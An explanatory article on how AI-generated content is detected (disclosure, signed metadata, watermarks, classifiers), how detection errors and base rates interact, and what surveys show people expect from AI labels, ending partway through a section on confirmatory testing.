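# What People Expect AI-Content Detection to Do, and What Detectors Can Do

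## How detection works and how its errors are counted

AI-content detection means determining whether an AI system made or altered a text, picture, video or recording. Social media companies use it to decide which posts to label, teachers use it to check homework, and newsrooms use it to check footage sent in by strangers. Methods range from asking uploaders whether they used AI to running software that looks for statistical traces of it in the pixels or words. Every method misses some AI-made items and can flag things that people made themselves.

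Suppose a reader on X, the social network, sees a photograph of a flooded street labeled "made with AI", but the woman who posted it insists in the replies that she took it from her window that morning. X was testing automated labels of roughly this sort in November 2026. Hutchinson (2026) reported in *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels* that the labels give the reason for the flag and describe how the poster used AI, and that posters can dispute them. The reason, which most readers don't get, helps the reader judge the label, because how likely a label is to be right depends heavily on how the platform detected the use of AI.

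### Four ways to find out

The simplest way to detect AI content is to ask the uploader. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, puts an "AI info" label on a post when the uploader discloses the use of AI or when its systems find an industry-standard marker in the file, according to Meta's *Labeling AI Content*. A disclosure is good evidence of AI use because uploaders know how they made the content and seldom gain by claiming AI falsely, though they may misunderstand what the platform wants them to declare. The lack of a disclosure is very weak evidence that AI wasn't used. Some creators ignored Instagram's existing requirement to label AI content, as Hutchinson (2026) notes in *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling*, and people who set out to deceive have the strongest reason not to disclose.

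A file can also carry a record of its origin in its metadata, which is information stored alongside the content, like the camera model and time in an ordinary photo. In signed metadata, the AI tool records that it made or changed the file and adds a cryptographic signature that reveals any later tampering with the record. The best-known version is Content Credentials, which is built on a standard called C2PA. A valid signature is strong evidence that the holder of a particular signing key attached the record to the file. It does not prove that the recorded history is true or complete, as Schnell (2026) notes in *Who Wrote This?*, an essay on the mathematics of text detection.

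A missing provenance record is almost no evidence that content was made without AI. The record is stored alongside the content, so a screenshot doesn't copy it, and many AI tools never write one. Plain text on a web page has no place to store it. Meta warns on its help page that not all AI content contains the information needed to identify it.

An AI system watermarks content by making small changes to the pixels or sound samples, or by adjusting its choice of words, in a pattern that people do not notice but a matching detector can find. Finding the pattern is good evidence that the content passed through a system that uses that watermark, though an attacker may try to copy the mark onto something else. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, a set of commitments that AI companies can sign, lists such copying among the attacks they should test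 for. Watermarking does not work on very short text, and the Code sets the minimum at 200 tokens (the word fragments that language models work in), or perhaps 150 English words.

A negative result means only that a detector found none of the particular marks it looks for, though readers can easily take it to mean that the file is real. Google, OpenAI, Meta and TikTok now all offer a provider's checking tool, a public page or app where anyone can test a file. Each tool recognises only its own company's output, according to EBU Spotlight (2026), a verification service of European public broadcasters. Meta's tool looks for Meta's watermark, so it will find nothing in a picture from Google's image generator. It will also miss a picture from an older model that predates the watermark, and possibly one that has been cropped or heavily compressed. EBU Spotlight saw Google's detector fail on a photo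 of a screen showing a Google AI image.

A classifier does not need marks in the file. Developers train it on AI-made and human-made examples to score new items, and it flags those that score above a chosen threshold. Nvidia's Synthetic Video Detector, for example, analyses statistical traces that often appear in generated video and scores each frame and the whole clip. This is the only way to catch content whose maker hid its origin and whose file carries no mark, which makes it attractive to platforms. A high score means only that an item resembles the AI-made examples used in training, and a low score means that it does not, which is also the result to expect for content from a new generator not covered in training. The Commission's Code calls this approach forensic detection and treats it as optional, on the ground that it was not yet mature enough to meet the legal requirements when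 the Code came out in June 2026.

Better software will reduce detection errors, but only down to a limit that Schnell calculates. The calculation assigns a probability to each text that people might write and to each text that AI systems might write. Some texts could come from either source. For these, the best possible detector picks the likelier source, and it is wrong whenever the other source produced the text. If half of all texts come from AI, the lowest average error that any detector can reach is half the overlap between the two probability distributions. With an overlap of 10%, that is five errors in every hundred texts. The limit is zero only if no text could come from both sources. This limit does not make detection hopeless, and a longer text may give the detector more to work with. Watermarks and signed records get around the limit by adding evidence that the text alone lacks.

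An "AI" label based on a signed record makes a very different claim from one based on a classifier's score, but on most platforms the two would look the same to the reader who sees the flooded street. The Code asks its signatories to say, where technically feasible, which method a detection result is based on. That commitment covers AI companies' own checking tools, but not labels in social media feeds.

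### What "made with AI" can mean

Suppose the woman did take the photograph, and then used an AI tool to brighten the sky. Whether the notice is right depends on what it means, and people who argue about whether a flag was wrong are often disagreeing about that.

Schnell lists several ways of writing an essay with AI. One writer drafts alone and has the machine correct the grammar. Another takes an outline from the machine but writes every sentence. A third supplies the argument, receives a finished draft and then rebuilds each paragraph. The person and the machine divide the ideas, structure and wording differently in each case, but a single label has to cover them all. He doubts that there is one boundary. A school might reasonably draw the line at ideas and a newspaper at wording.

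The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) are the most detailed official attempt to define which outputs AI companies must mark under EU law. Under these non-binding guidelines, a mark is needed when an AI system generates new material or manipulates existing material, and when human and AI material are mixed. What the Commission calls standard editing does not need a mark. This includes grammar correction, spellchecking, translation, noise reduction, small colour adjustments, and even colourising black-and-white pictures. Marks are needed for summaries, for paraphrases that change style, structure and meaning, and for removing a person from a photo where that changes what the photo conveys.

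A machine translation of a human-written article is exempt even though the author wrote none of its sentences, presumably because the meaning is still hers. A classifier that sees only the finished text has no information about where the meaning came from, so it may well flag the translation. Whether this counts as an error depends on the definition one uses.

In May 2024 Meta began labeling posts "Made with AI" and soon found that the label was appearing on pictures with only minor AI edits, which surprised the people who had made them. Partnership on AI's *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback* reports that Meta changed the wording to "AI info" to cover both making and editing. Meta now shows the label on the post itself when markers in the file indicate that AI created the content, and in a menu when they indicate that AI only modified it.

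The four methods differ in how well they can support such a distinction. Signed metadata can support it best, because the tool can record that it removed an object or changed a colour. A watermark shows that the content went through a system. Google, for example, watermarks pictures that its tools have altered as well as those they generated from scratch, so a real photograph can carry the mark. An uploader's declaration depends on what she thought the rule was. A classifier's definition of AI content comes from the people who sorted its training examples into "AI" and "human", and if they had no category for edited photographs, its verdict on one is hard to interpret. Schnell advises asking exactly what counted as AI in the data behind an accuracy figure before looking at the figure itself.

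### Counting the errors

Counting a detector's errors is straightforward once someone has decided what counts as AI-made. In an invented example, a platform checks 100 posts, 20 of which are AI-made.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Really AI-made | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Really human-made | 4 | 76 | 80 |
| All | 22 | 78 | 100 |

The base rate, or prevalence, is the share of all checked items that are AI-made, here 20 in 100. Sensitivity is the share of AI-made items that the detector flags, 18 of 20, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of human-made items that it flags, 4 of 80, or 5%. The positive predictive value, which answers the reader's question about the flooded street, is the share of flagged items that are AI-made, 18 of 22, or about 82%.

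A 5% false positive rate means that a detector flags 5% of human-made posts, which does not imply that 95% of its flags are right. The detector's makers can measure its sensitivity and false positive rate in a laboratory, on items whose origin they know. The share of flags that are right, called the positive predictive value, also depends on how much AI content is in the feed, and it can be very low when there is little.

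The percentage a detector displays may not be any of these numbers. Schnell notes that "98% AI-generated" could be a raw score shown as a percentage, a rank against some reference collection, or the estimated fraction of sentences that look machine-written. Most people will read it as a 98% chance that AI wrote the text.

Someone at the company also chooses the detector's threshold. On the same 100 posts, a lower threshold might catch all 20 AI-made posts but wrongly flag 6 human ones. A high enough threshold might flag no human posts but catch only 14 of the 20 AI-made ones. The threshold used in the table is between these two, and there the detector misses 2 AI-made posts and wrongly flags 4 human ones. All three settings get 94 posts right and 6 wrong, so a company could truthfully advertise each as "94% accurate". But with the low threshold all six errors affect people who did nothing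 wrong, while with the high one all six are AI-made posts that go undetected. A detector that never flagged anything would be 80% accurate on these posts, since 80 of them are human-made.

### What the flag is for

Which threshold is best depends on what happens to a post after the detector flags it.

The mildest use is to inform readers. If the notice on the flooded street is wrong, some people will doubt a real photograph and its owner will be annoyed. The harm is not always small, for example when the photo is evidence of something, but readers can weigh the notice against other evidence, and the poster can contest it. A fairly low threshold is defensible here if the notice makes clear how uncertain the result is. In an article on X, Hutchinson expects users to be less likely to share a post that carries an AI flag, so a label meant only to inform may also reduce the post's audience.

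On 2 December 2026, Instagram announced that it would stop recommending realistic AI-generated posts whose creators had not labelled them, but admitted that "our systems may not always get this right". When the systems wrongly flag a post, readers will mostly not notice because it simply reaches fewer of them, but the creator may depend on that reach for a living. The creator can either disclose that the content is AI-made or ask for a review, according to *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content That's Been Choking* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). For a photographer with a genuine picture, the first option means making a false statement about her own work. If enough people choose it because it is quicker, the platform's record of what is AI-made becomes less accurate.

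Accounts that repeatedly post unlabelled AI content are also no longer recommended to new users, so the flag begins to penalize a person. Schools go further when they treat a detector's score as proof of cheating. A false positive held against an identifiable person is a false accusation, and accusing someone needs much more support than labelling content does. Schnell breaks the reasoning into steps: the text resembles machine output, therefore a machine produced it, therefore this student used AI, therefore this student broke the rules. Each "therefore" needs its own evidence, and a detector can provide it for at most the first one or two. For example, a student may have used a grammar tool that the rules allow.

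Of the three thresholds, only the high one, which caught 14 and wrongly flagged nobody, looks tolerable for this use, and even it is less reassuring than it seems. A detector that makes no mistakes on 80 human posts could still make many on 80,000. Schnell would rather gather new evidence than trust a more confident classifier, for example by looking at the student's drafts, having her write under supervision, or asking her why she chose a particular example and seeing whether she can defend the argument when an assumption changes. These checks can go wrong too, since some people freeze in an oral exam, but they produce evidence about the student herself.

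## What surveys say people expect

How many wrong flags a platform should risk depends partly on what its users want, and the main evidence of that is opinion polls. These cover whether people want to know if content is AI-made, whether they want labels, whom they hold responsible, and whether they believe that anyone can detect AI reliably. Large majorities want to know and want labels. Answers about responsibility and detection vary widely with the wording of the question.

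### Wanting to know and wanting labels

The Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed 5,023 US adults from 9 to 15 June 2025, asking how important it was to them to be able to tell whether pictures, video and text "were made by artificial intelligence (AI) or made by people". For 76% it was extremely important (46%) or very important (30%), and only 6% called it not too important or not at all important. Pew recruits its panel by random sampling of home addresses, so nearly every adult has a chance of selection (*From political speeches to songs, how would Americans react*).

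Search Engine Journal's *Pew: Most Americans Want AI Labels, Few Trust Detection*, an article for marketers, gives the 76% as the share who "want AI content labeled", but Pew's question does not mention labels. Someone who wants to be able to tell whether content is AI-made might hope for a label, a checking tool or a better ability to spot it themselves. The headline's claim about trust in detection is also misleading, because Pew asked people about their own ability to spot AI, not about detection software.

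Polls that do ask about labels find even more support. For Boston University's *Big margins support protections against AI-powered "deepfakes" on social media* (2025), the polling company Ipsos surveyed Americans online from 22 to 25 August 2025. It found that 84% agreed that AI-generated content on social media "should be clearly labeled and watermarked", and 4% disagreed. The statement combines two requests, because a watermark is usually hidden from readers, though respondents may well have pictured a visible stamp. It also appeared among statements about fakes of people's voices and faces, which probably made respondents think first of harmful uses of AI.

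The largest of these polls is Meltwater's *Trust in the Age of Generative AI* (2026). YouGov surveyed 9,869 adults online between 26 February and 5 March 2026 in Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Singapore, the UK and the US. On average across the seven countries, 86% said it was important that content "explicitly states if it was created using generative AI", and 9% said it was not. The question seems to be about disclosure by whoever made the content, so the result gives little idea of whether people would also want software to judge posts whose makers disclose nothing.

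South Koreans gave similar answers when the research firm Opensurvey surveyed 900 people who had used YouTube, Instagram or TikTok in the past month. Jin (2026) writes in the news report *AI면 AI라고 밝혀라* ("If it's AI, say it's AI") that 85.6% saw a need for labels and 54.1% called them absolutely necessary. For advertisements and reviews, 37.8% also wanted to know which parts AI had made. This is harder to provide, because only some detection methods can distinguish a retouched picture from one that AI made entirely.

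Support was much lower in a survey of 2,443 American social media users that the technology site CNET described in *Half of US Adults Who Use Social Media Want Better Labels on AI Posts*. Half thought AI content needed better labelling. According to *Can You Identify AI Content?* (O'Rourke, 2026), 36% wanted tighter rules for it on social media, such as labelling requirements or limits on how often it appears, and 21% wanted platforms to ban it. Respondents may have been choosing from a list of opinions, and an opinion on a list usually gets fewer votes than it would as a separate agree-or-disagree statement. Some of those who wanted a ban may also have seen no point in better labels.

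Half of adults would publish work made mainly by AI without saying so, although they think others should disclose it, according to a survey described in Cawley (2026), *Half of adults admit they would publish work created mainly by AI*. If they behave as they say, a system that relies on uploaders to disclose AI use will miss much of what the same people want labelled.

Few people have much experience of AI labels. *Generative AI and News Report 2025* (Simon, Nielsen and Fletcher, 2025) reports a YouGov survey of about 2,000 people in each of six countries (Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, the UK and the US), conducted between 5 June and 15 July 2025. Although 77% said they used news daily, only 19% said they saw AI labels on news daily and 28% weekly. About 15% often or always suspected that a news outlet had used AI without labelling it. This share was 30% in Argentina and around 10%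 in Japan and the European countries. The figures cover news, not social media posts in general, and depend on respondents' memory. People could rarely see labels because outlets publish little AI content, because outlets leave it unlabelled, or because readers overlook the labels.

### Whether people think they can spot AI themselves

Alongside its question about importance, Pew asked people how confident they were that they could tell AI-made pictures, video and text from those made by people. 12% were extremely or very confident, and 53% were not too or not at all confident. Seven weeks later, *Most Americans feel able to spot AI-generated content*, from the American pollster Verasight, reported that 57% of 1,509 adults were confident that they could tell. In November 2025 the figure was 71% among 1,000 adults, according to Verasight's *Seven-in-ten Americans feel confident spotting AI-generated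 videos*.

Most of the gap exists because Pew left people who were "somewhat confident" out of its 12%, while Verasight included them in its totals.

| Poll | What people judged | Answers above "somewhat" | Adding "somewhat confident" | "Not at all confident" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, June 2025 | Pictures, video and text | 12% | 47% | 18% |
| Verasight, July–August 2025 | Text, images or video | 16% | 57% | 12% |
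| Verasight, November 2025 | Videos | about 45% | 71% | 13% |

The same words also mean different things on different scales. "Somewhat confident" was the middle of Pew's five answers, but in Verasight's summer poll it was the second-highest of four, above "not very" and "not at all". The November poll offered "completely", "fairly", "somewhat", "slightly" and "not at all", so four of the five answers expressed some confidence. It also asked only about video, which people may think is easier to judge than text. The share with no confidence at all varied little across these polls, from 12% to 18%.

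Other polls fall in the same range. In Meltwater's seven-country survey, 58% agreed with the statement "I think I can spot AI-generated content", from 47% in Germany to 66% in Canada. CNET found that 44% of American social media users were confident they could tell real content from content created or altered by AI. The mention of altered content may have made people more cautious, since a retouched photo is harder to recognise than a fully generated one.

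The sharpest conflict is with a survey by Malwarebytes, a company that sells security software. Help Net Security's *9 out of 10 people can no longer distinguish real from AI-generated content* (2026) reports that 85% of 1,500 adults in the US, the UK, Austria, Germany and Switzerland said they could no longer tell what was real from what was AI-generated, up from 66% in 2025. In Meltwater's poll a few months earlier, 62% of Americans and 61% of Britons thought they could spot AI content. Different samples may explain some of the gap, but many people seem willing to agree with both ideas. In Meltwater's poll, 87% worried that "I (or others)" would be unable to tell what was real, including many who thought they could spot AI themselves. The words "or others" allowed people to agree even if they were worried only about other people.

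Confidence is also a poor guide to skill. In Meltwater's poll, 80% of people aged 18 to 24 thought they could spot AI content, twice the share among those over 55. The Nation (2026) describes a test in the spring 2026 Yale Youth Poll that showed participants two stock headshots and two made with Google DeepMind's image generator Nano Banana 2.0. People aged 18 to 34 were overwhelmingly confident that they could detect AI content, yet 80% of them identified the AI images only half the time, about what guessing would achieve. Four pictures are a very short test, and headshots without any background offer few clues, but the result is still a reason not to treat young people's confidence as expertise.

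ZINE's *A Report on AI Content Detection & Reality* argues that when people rate their ability to spot AI content, their answers measure how they see themselves. In the YouGov poll it draws on, of over a thousand Americans, 59% were confident in that ability, but 61% said that several times a week they came across content they could not identify as AI or human. ZINE also doubts the 52% who said they search to verify content they are unsure about, because checking takes far more time than most people spend on a post. O'Rourke's summary of the CNET survey suggests more modest checking: 60% looked for visual clues such as distorted hands, 30% looked for labels, 25% searched for the image elsewhere, and 5% used a deepfake detection tool.

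Several of these polls had sponsors that gain from particular answers. Malwarebytes benefits when people feel unable to protect themselves. Meltwater sells media monitoring to companies and ends its report with an offer to help them build trust. Pangram, which makes an AI detector, published *67% of People Consuming Online Content Are Spotting Misleading Info from AI* (2026). For that report, YouGov surveyed 2,557 US adults from 9 to 13 April 2026, and 56% believed they could tell AI-made content from human-made content.

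YouGov did the fieldwork for both Meltwater and Pangram, and the figures may be accurate. Sponsors influence surveys mainly by choosing which questions to ask and which answers to put in the headline. Pangram's headline figure of 67% is the share of online users who said they had seen false or misleading AI content. Respondents judged for themselves whether AI had made the content and whether it was false. The article also gives shares of 55% for Gen Z, 47% for millennials and 43% for each of the next two generations. An overall share cannot be higher than the share in every group that makes it up, so the 67% must come from a different question or a different set of people than the generational figures.

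### Whom people hold responsible

Responsibility can mean the authority to make the rules or the duty to answer for harm. *Most people want platforms (not governments) to be responsible for moderating content* reports a 2024 study by the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford. The study asked about both meanings, using representative samples in the US, the UK, Germany, Brazil, Spain, Argentina, Japan and South Korea.

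Respondents had to choose whether platforms or the national government should have greater responsibility for setting rules on permitted content. For social networks, video sites, messaging apps and search engines, between 51% and 70% in each country chose the platforms. Respondents were less inclined to choose the companies when asked about generative AI. In the UK, 50% chose the government, and in the US and Germany slightly more people chose the government than the companies.

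The Reuters Institute asked whether platforms should be held responsible "for showing potentially false information that users post". A clear majority in every country said yes, including nearly two-thirds in the US and Germany, where support was weakest. Political differences were modest, with 80% of people on the left and 65% on the right wanting social networks held responsible. The question covers false information of any origin, so a "yes" is not a request for AI detection. It would include a genuine photo with a false caption but not an accurate illustration made with AI.

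Verasight's *Few Americans think platforms are responsible for AI content* seems to contradict this. From 6 to 16 March 2026, Verasight asked 1,000 US adults to rank four options by how much responsibility they bore for harmful political content generated by AI systems. Only 12% gave first place to the platform where the content appeared, while 32% put it second, 34% third and 21% fourth.

The two results are compatible. Respondents in the Reuters study could hold social networks, video sites and messaging apps all responsible at once, while Verasight's respondents had to rank four candidates. Someone who blames the platform heavily, but blames the person who made the fake a little more, would answer "yes" in the first poll and put the platform second in the other. If people had ordered the four candidates at random, each would have come first a quarter of the time, with an average rank of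 2.5. The platform's average rank works out to about 2.6, close to the random average. Verasight's headline therefore claims too much, because a low rank for the platform does not show that people think it bears no responsibility. The polls also covered different subjects, and harmful political content made with AI has an obvious culprit in whoever made it.

In AP-NORC's *The Evolving News Landscape*, a February 2026 survey of American teenagers and adults, respondents could blame several parties for misinformation. They mainly blamed politicians and social media companies. Politicians were blamed by 66% of respondents, and local news, which received the least blame, by 35%.

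Apparent support for government action also depends on how the question is asked. When the Reuters Institute made people choose, most preferred platforms to government. Meltwater offered no alternative when it asked whether there should be greater government regulation of the use and disclosure of generative AI in content creation, and 80% of Americans and 89% of Britons agreed. A national poll released on 30 March (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) found that 74% of US adults thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, and 76% thought businesses were not doing enough to be transparent about their use of it. Quinnipiac sells neither detectors nor brand advice, so its figures suggest that the demand for openness is not just a product of commercially sponsored surveys.

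None of these questions asks whether platforms should search for AI content themselves. A Boston University poll came closest, with 81% agreeing that platforms should have to remove unauthorised deepfakes "just as they would pull down copyrighted music". Finding deepfakes is harder than this comparison suggests, because software can match a copyrighted song against a stored copy, but a newly made fake has no original on file. In that poll, 79% supported an appeals process for people whose voice or face someone had imitated. The poll did not ask about appeals for people whose genuine photos a platform had flagged.

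### What people think of detectors and their errors

No pollster appears to have asked a representative sample how accurate they think AI detectors are, or how many wrong flags they would accept in return for labels. The 84% in Boston University's poll and the 86% in Meltwater's were responding to the idea of labels that are always right, since nobody told them that a real photograph might be labeled as AI-generated. Pangram's figure has the same weakness. Three-quarters of online users were interested in a tool that alerts them when they are seeing AI-generated content, a description that assumes the tool works. The page with that figure also advertises Pangram's own tools as 99.98% accurate.

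The closest substitute is *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, a 2025 study by Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues. In April 2025 they recruited 1,354 people in the US and the EU through Prolific, a paid-survey website. The sample is not representative, and 54% of participants were under 35. Participants saw 24 simulated social media posts. One group saw an "AI-Generated" label on every AI image and on nothing else. For another group, a third of the posts were mislabelled, with the label missing from some AI images and added to some human-made ones.

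The researchers then told both groups that labelling systems make mistakes and asked about them. Almost half of all respondents (47.5%) said that missing an AI image and wrongly labelling a human-made one were equally bad. About a third (33.6%) thought missed AI images were worse, and 17.4% thought wrong labels were worse. Most expected users to lose trust in labels even if mistakes were rare. Yet 75.7% wanted such labels on real platforms, and 13.5% did not. This is the best evidence available that people still support labels when they know the labels can be wrong, though the researchers did not tell participants how often mistakes happen.

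People were also bad at noticing errors. In the group whose labels were all correct, 48.9% thought they had seen human-made images wrongly labelled as AI, compared with 52.8% in the group that had seen them. For missing labels, the shares were 67.3% and 72%. The researchers point out that their wording invited suspicion, because they asked about mistakes just after explaining that mistakes happen. Even so, a poll on how accurate people think labels are might measure their general distrust more than anything they have observed.

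Höltervennhoff and colleagues held five online focus groups, with 18 participants in all, between December 2024 and February 2025, and the discussions help explain these answers. When asked how platforms find AI images, many participants thought of automatic detection and few thought of metadata. Some doubted detectors because they had seen chatbots make mistakes, and one had "zero confidence" in any of the methods. A few were surprised that a system could label a human-made image as AI. Half worried more about missed AI images than about human-made images labeled as AI, and a few reasoned that other pictures can usually confirm a real event. That reasoning works for a photo of a public event, but much less for a student's essay or a painter's work, which may have nothing to be compared with.

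The groups disagreed about how many mistakes were tolerable. Some participants would accept an occasional one because they distrusted social media anyway, while another said there had to be "like zero error". A few would lose trust faster if the system missed images that were obviously AI-made. But a system that reads only metadata can miss even a picture with six-fingered hands.

Pollsters could test how far support depends on accuracy. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026), a paper on using simulated respondents to improve experiments, describes an experiment they could build on. Respondents imagine a platform that labels AI content automatically, and half of them also learn that it can miss AI content and mislabel human work. Everyone then rates the same four posts for accuracy and trustworthiness, among other things. This measures how the warning changes the way people judge posts, but not how many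 errors they would accept.

A question about acceptable errors would need numbers, because "equally bad" is hard to turn into a policy. In the invented example of 100 posts, each of the three thresholds produced six errors, so someone who considered a missed AI post exactly as bad as a wrong flag would have no reason to prefer one threshold over another. It is hard to believe that nearly half of the public would be indifferent between six undetected AI pictures and six photographers wrongly labelled. A pollster could ask whether people want a system that, like the middle threshold, catches 18 of every 20 AI posts but also flags 4 of every 80 human ones. People might answer differently if the pollster said instead that 4 of every 22 of the system's flags are wrong.

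## Why an accurate detector can be mostly wrong

The detector that was wrong on 4 of its 22 flags was checking a set of posts in which one in five was AI-made. If AI content is rare enough, even a very accurate detector will flag more human work than AI work. Doctors face the same problem when they test large numbers of people for a rare disease, and their ways of dealing with it partly apply to AI detection.

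### A million posts

Suppose a platform runs a detector over a million posts, of which 10,000 (1%) are AI-made and 990,000 are human-written. The detector has a sensitivity of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%, so it sorts about 99% of all posts correctly.

If 10,000 of a million posts are AI-made, a detector that flags 95% of the AI-made posts and 1% of the human posts will flag 9,500 AI-made posts and 9,900 human ones. Only about 49% of its 19,400 flags are right. The false positive rate is much lower than the sensitivity, but it applies to a group 99 times as large.

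The same steps work for any detector. The share of all posts that are AI-made and flagged is the base rate times the sensitivity. The share that are human-made and flagged is the rest of the posts times the false positive rate. The positive predictive value is the first share divided by the sum of both:

positive predictive value = (base rate × sensitivity) ÷ (base rate × sensitivity + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate)

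In the example, this is 0.0095 ÷ (0.0095 + 0.0099), or 0.49. The formula applies Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence. In the next table, the sensitivity stays at 95% and one other number changes at a time.

| A million posts | Right flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% AI-made, false positive rate 1% | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49% |
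| 50% AI-made, false positive rate 1% | 475,000 | 5,000 | 99% |
| 1% AI-made, false positive rate 1 in 10,000 | 9,500 | 99 | 99% |

The first and second rows use the same detector and differ only in the feed. Schnell gets a similar change with a weaker detector that wrongly flags 5% of human essays. Its flags are right 16% of the time when 1% of essays are AI-made and 95% of the time when half are.

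This happens in medical testing. *Performance of HIV rapid testing algorithm in Nigeria* (Patel, Ikpe and colleagues, 2022) analysed a household survey that tested 204,930 people, about 1.4% of whom had HIV. The first rapid test gave a negative result to 98.9% of the people without the virus, which met the international standard. Yet only 2,800 of the 5,103 people who tested positive on it, or 55%, turned out to have HIV.

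Half of a detector's flags are wrong when base rate × sensitivity equals (1 − base rate) × false positive rate. This happens when the base rate is false positive rate ÷ (sensitivity + false positive rate), and below that break-even rate, most flags are wrong. For the example, the break-even rate is 0.01 ÷ 0.96, or 1.04%, so slightly more than half the flags are wrong in a feed with 1% AI content. With a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000, the break-even rate drops to about one AI-made post in 9,500. For any detector that catches nearly all AI content, the break-even rate is roughly the same as the false positive rate. If such a detector wrongly flags 5% of human work, most of its flags are wrong wherever less than about 5% of the work is AI-made.

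When AI content is rare, lowering the false positive rate therefore helps much more than raising the sensitivity. If the detector in the example caught every AI-made post, the share of its flags that are correct would rise only from 49% to 50%. Halving its false positive rate instead would raise that share to 66%.

*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) found the same pattern among AI models that look for invented references in scientific papers. DeepSeek-V3.2 caught 91% of the invented references and Gemini 2.5 Pro only 48%, but DeepSeek also flagged 70% of the genuine references, against 5% for Gemini. If 2% of references are invented, about 16% of Gemini's flags would be right and less than 3% of DeepSeek's. Gemini's flags would be right more often at any base rate, because the ranking depends only on the ratio of sensitivity to false positive rate. In the example of a million posts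 that ratio is 95, so a flag multiplies the odds that a post is AI-made by 95. That is strong evidence, but the odds start so low, at 1 to 99, that they rise only to 95 to 99, or about even.

Making the flags more accurate is harder than the third row of the table suggests, because raising the threshold also lowers the sensitivity. If the sensitivity fell by half, about 98% of the flags would still be correct, but the detector would miss 5,250 of the 10,000 AI-made posts.

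A very low false positive rate is also hard to measure. Ali (2026), in *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection*, tested image detectors on 2,000 human-made pictures. He notes that even a detector with no false positives on them could have an actual false positive rate as high as 0.18%. Such a detector could wrongly flag anywhere from none to nearly 1,800 of the million posts. Rates measured on test data may also not hold elsewhere. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, set a classifier's threshold to give 1% false positives on test data, but it wrongly flagged 4.5% of real English-language web pages. At that rate, about 18% of the flags in the example would be right.

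### How many people, and how likely each flag is to be right

In both the second and third rows of the table, 99% of flags are right, but the detector wrongly flags 5,000 human posts in one and 99 in the other. The number of wrong flags depends on the false positive rate and on how much human content the detector checks. The chance that a given flag is right also depends on how much AI content the detector checks and what share of it the detector catches.

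As AI content spreads, a larger share of a detector's flags can be correct even though it wrongly flags just as many people. Suppose AI use rises from 1% to 50% of posts but people keep posting as much of their own work as before. The million-post feed grows to 1.98 million, and the detector still wrongly flags the same 9,900 human posts. But it now also correctly flags 940,500 AI posts, so 99% of its flags are right. The company can truthfully report a great improvement, but the people it wrongly flags are no better off. They may even be worse off, because a moderator who knows that 99% of flags are right will have less patience with appeals.

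Different people need different figures. A reader who sees a label wants to know the chance that it is right. The staff who handle appeals need to know the number of wrong flags. A photographer who never uses AI needs only the false positive rate for pictures like hers, because that is the chance that any picture she posts will be wrongly flagged, no matter how many fakes other people upload.

*The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025), a mathematical paper on systems that pick out suspects from a population, distinguishes the chance that a flagged person is a real target from the chance that the system flags at least one innocent person. The second is close to 100% at any large scale. Even with a false positive rate of one in a million, the 990,000 human posts in the example would give a 63% chance of at least one wrong flag. A platform can promise to make wrong flags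 rare and easy to correct, but not to eliminate them.

The base rate also varies within a platform, so a reader should use the rate that fits the post she is looking at. If only one post in a thousand in a neighbourhood group is AI-made, the example's detector would be right about 9% of the time when it flags a photo of a flooded street there. On an account that posts little but fantasy landscapes, its flags might be nearly always right. Visokay and colleagues found that AI text was more than twice as common on the least-linked websites as on the most-linked ones in August 2026. Someone who checks mostly human work, such as old family photos or the essays of a supervised class, should expect only a small share of the flags to be right, whatever the platform's average is.

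### One author, many checks

The more often a person posts, the more likely a detector is to wrongly flag her at least once. Suppose she makes 200 posts a year, all her own work, on a platform with a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, a tenth of the rate in the main example. Each post has a 99.9% chance of not being flagged. If the errors are independent, the chance that none of the 200 is flagged is 0.999 to the power of 200, or 82%. She therefore has an 18% chance of at least one wrong flag in a year, and 45% over three years. With a false positive rate of 1%, the chance would be 87% in a single year.

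False positives also add up when an institution checks several pieces of work and flags a person if any one of them is flagged. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) counted the applicants to an American master's program who had submitted at least one essay that the detector GPTZero classified as AI-written. Each applicant wrote five essays, so a false positive rate of 1% per essay would flag about 5% of honest applicants. In the three admissions cycles before applicants could have used ChatGPT, GPTZero flagged almost nobody, so its false positive rate on these essays must have been far below 1%. Before using a detector, a school can run the same check on its own essays from before ChatGPT, counting flagged students as well as flagged essays.

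The 18% assumes that wrong flags fall at random. If they instead depend on a person's style or equipment, far fewer people get a wrong flag, but those who do get many. Together, 1,000 such authors would make 200,000 posts a year and receive about 200 wrong flags. If the flags fell at random, about 180 authors would get at least one, and most of those would get exactly one. But the average rate would be the same if the detector never wrongly flagged 990 of the authors and wrongly flagged a tenth of the posts by the other ten, who would each get about 20 wrong flags a year.

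Real errors seem to lie somewhere between these extremes. Visokay and colleagues found that their classifier's false positives were concentrated on particular websites, probably because pages on those sites shared a template that triggered it. Whether errors are random or concentrated matters a great deal for rules that punish repeated flags, such as Instagram's. If errors fall at random, waiting for a second flag protects most honest people, and only about 18 of the 1,000 authors would get two or more in a year. If errors always fall on the same ten authors, the rule would catch all ten, and their long records of flags would make them look especially guilty.

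### What a second test adds

Doctors seldom rely on one positive result when a disease is rare. *Preventing HIV misdiagnosis* (2023), a World Health Organization (WHO) note to national testing programmes, recommends three consecutive positive results, each from a different test, before anyone receives an HIV diagnosis. The aim is for at least 99% of diagnoses to be right. Until 2019, two positive tests were enough in countries where more than 5% of people had HIV. WHO dropped that exception because programmes had already found most people with the virus, so fewer of those still coming for testing had it and a growing share of diagnoses were wrong.

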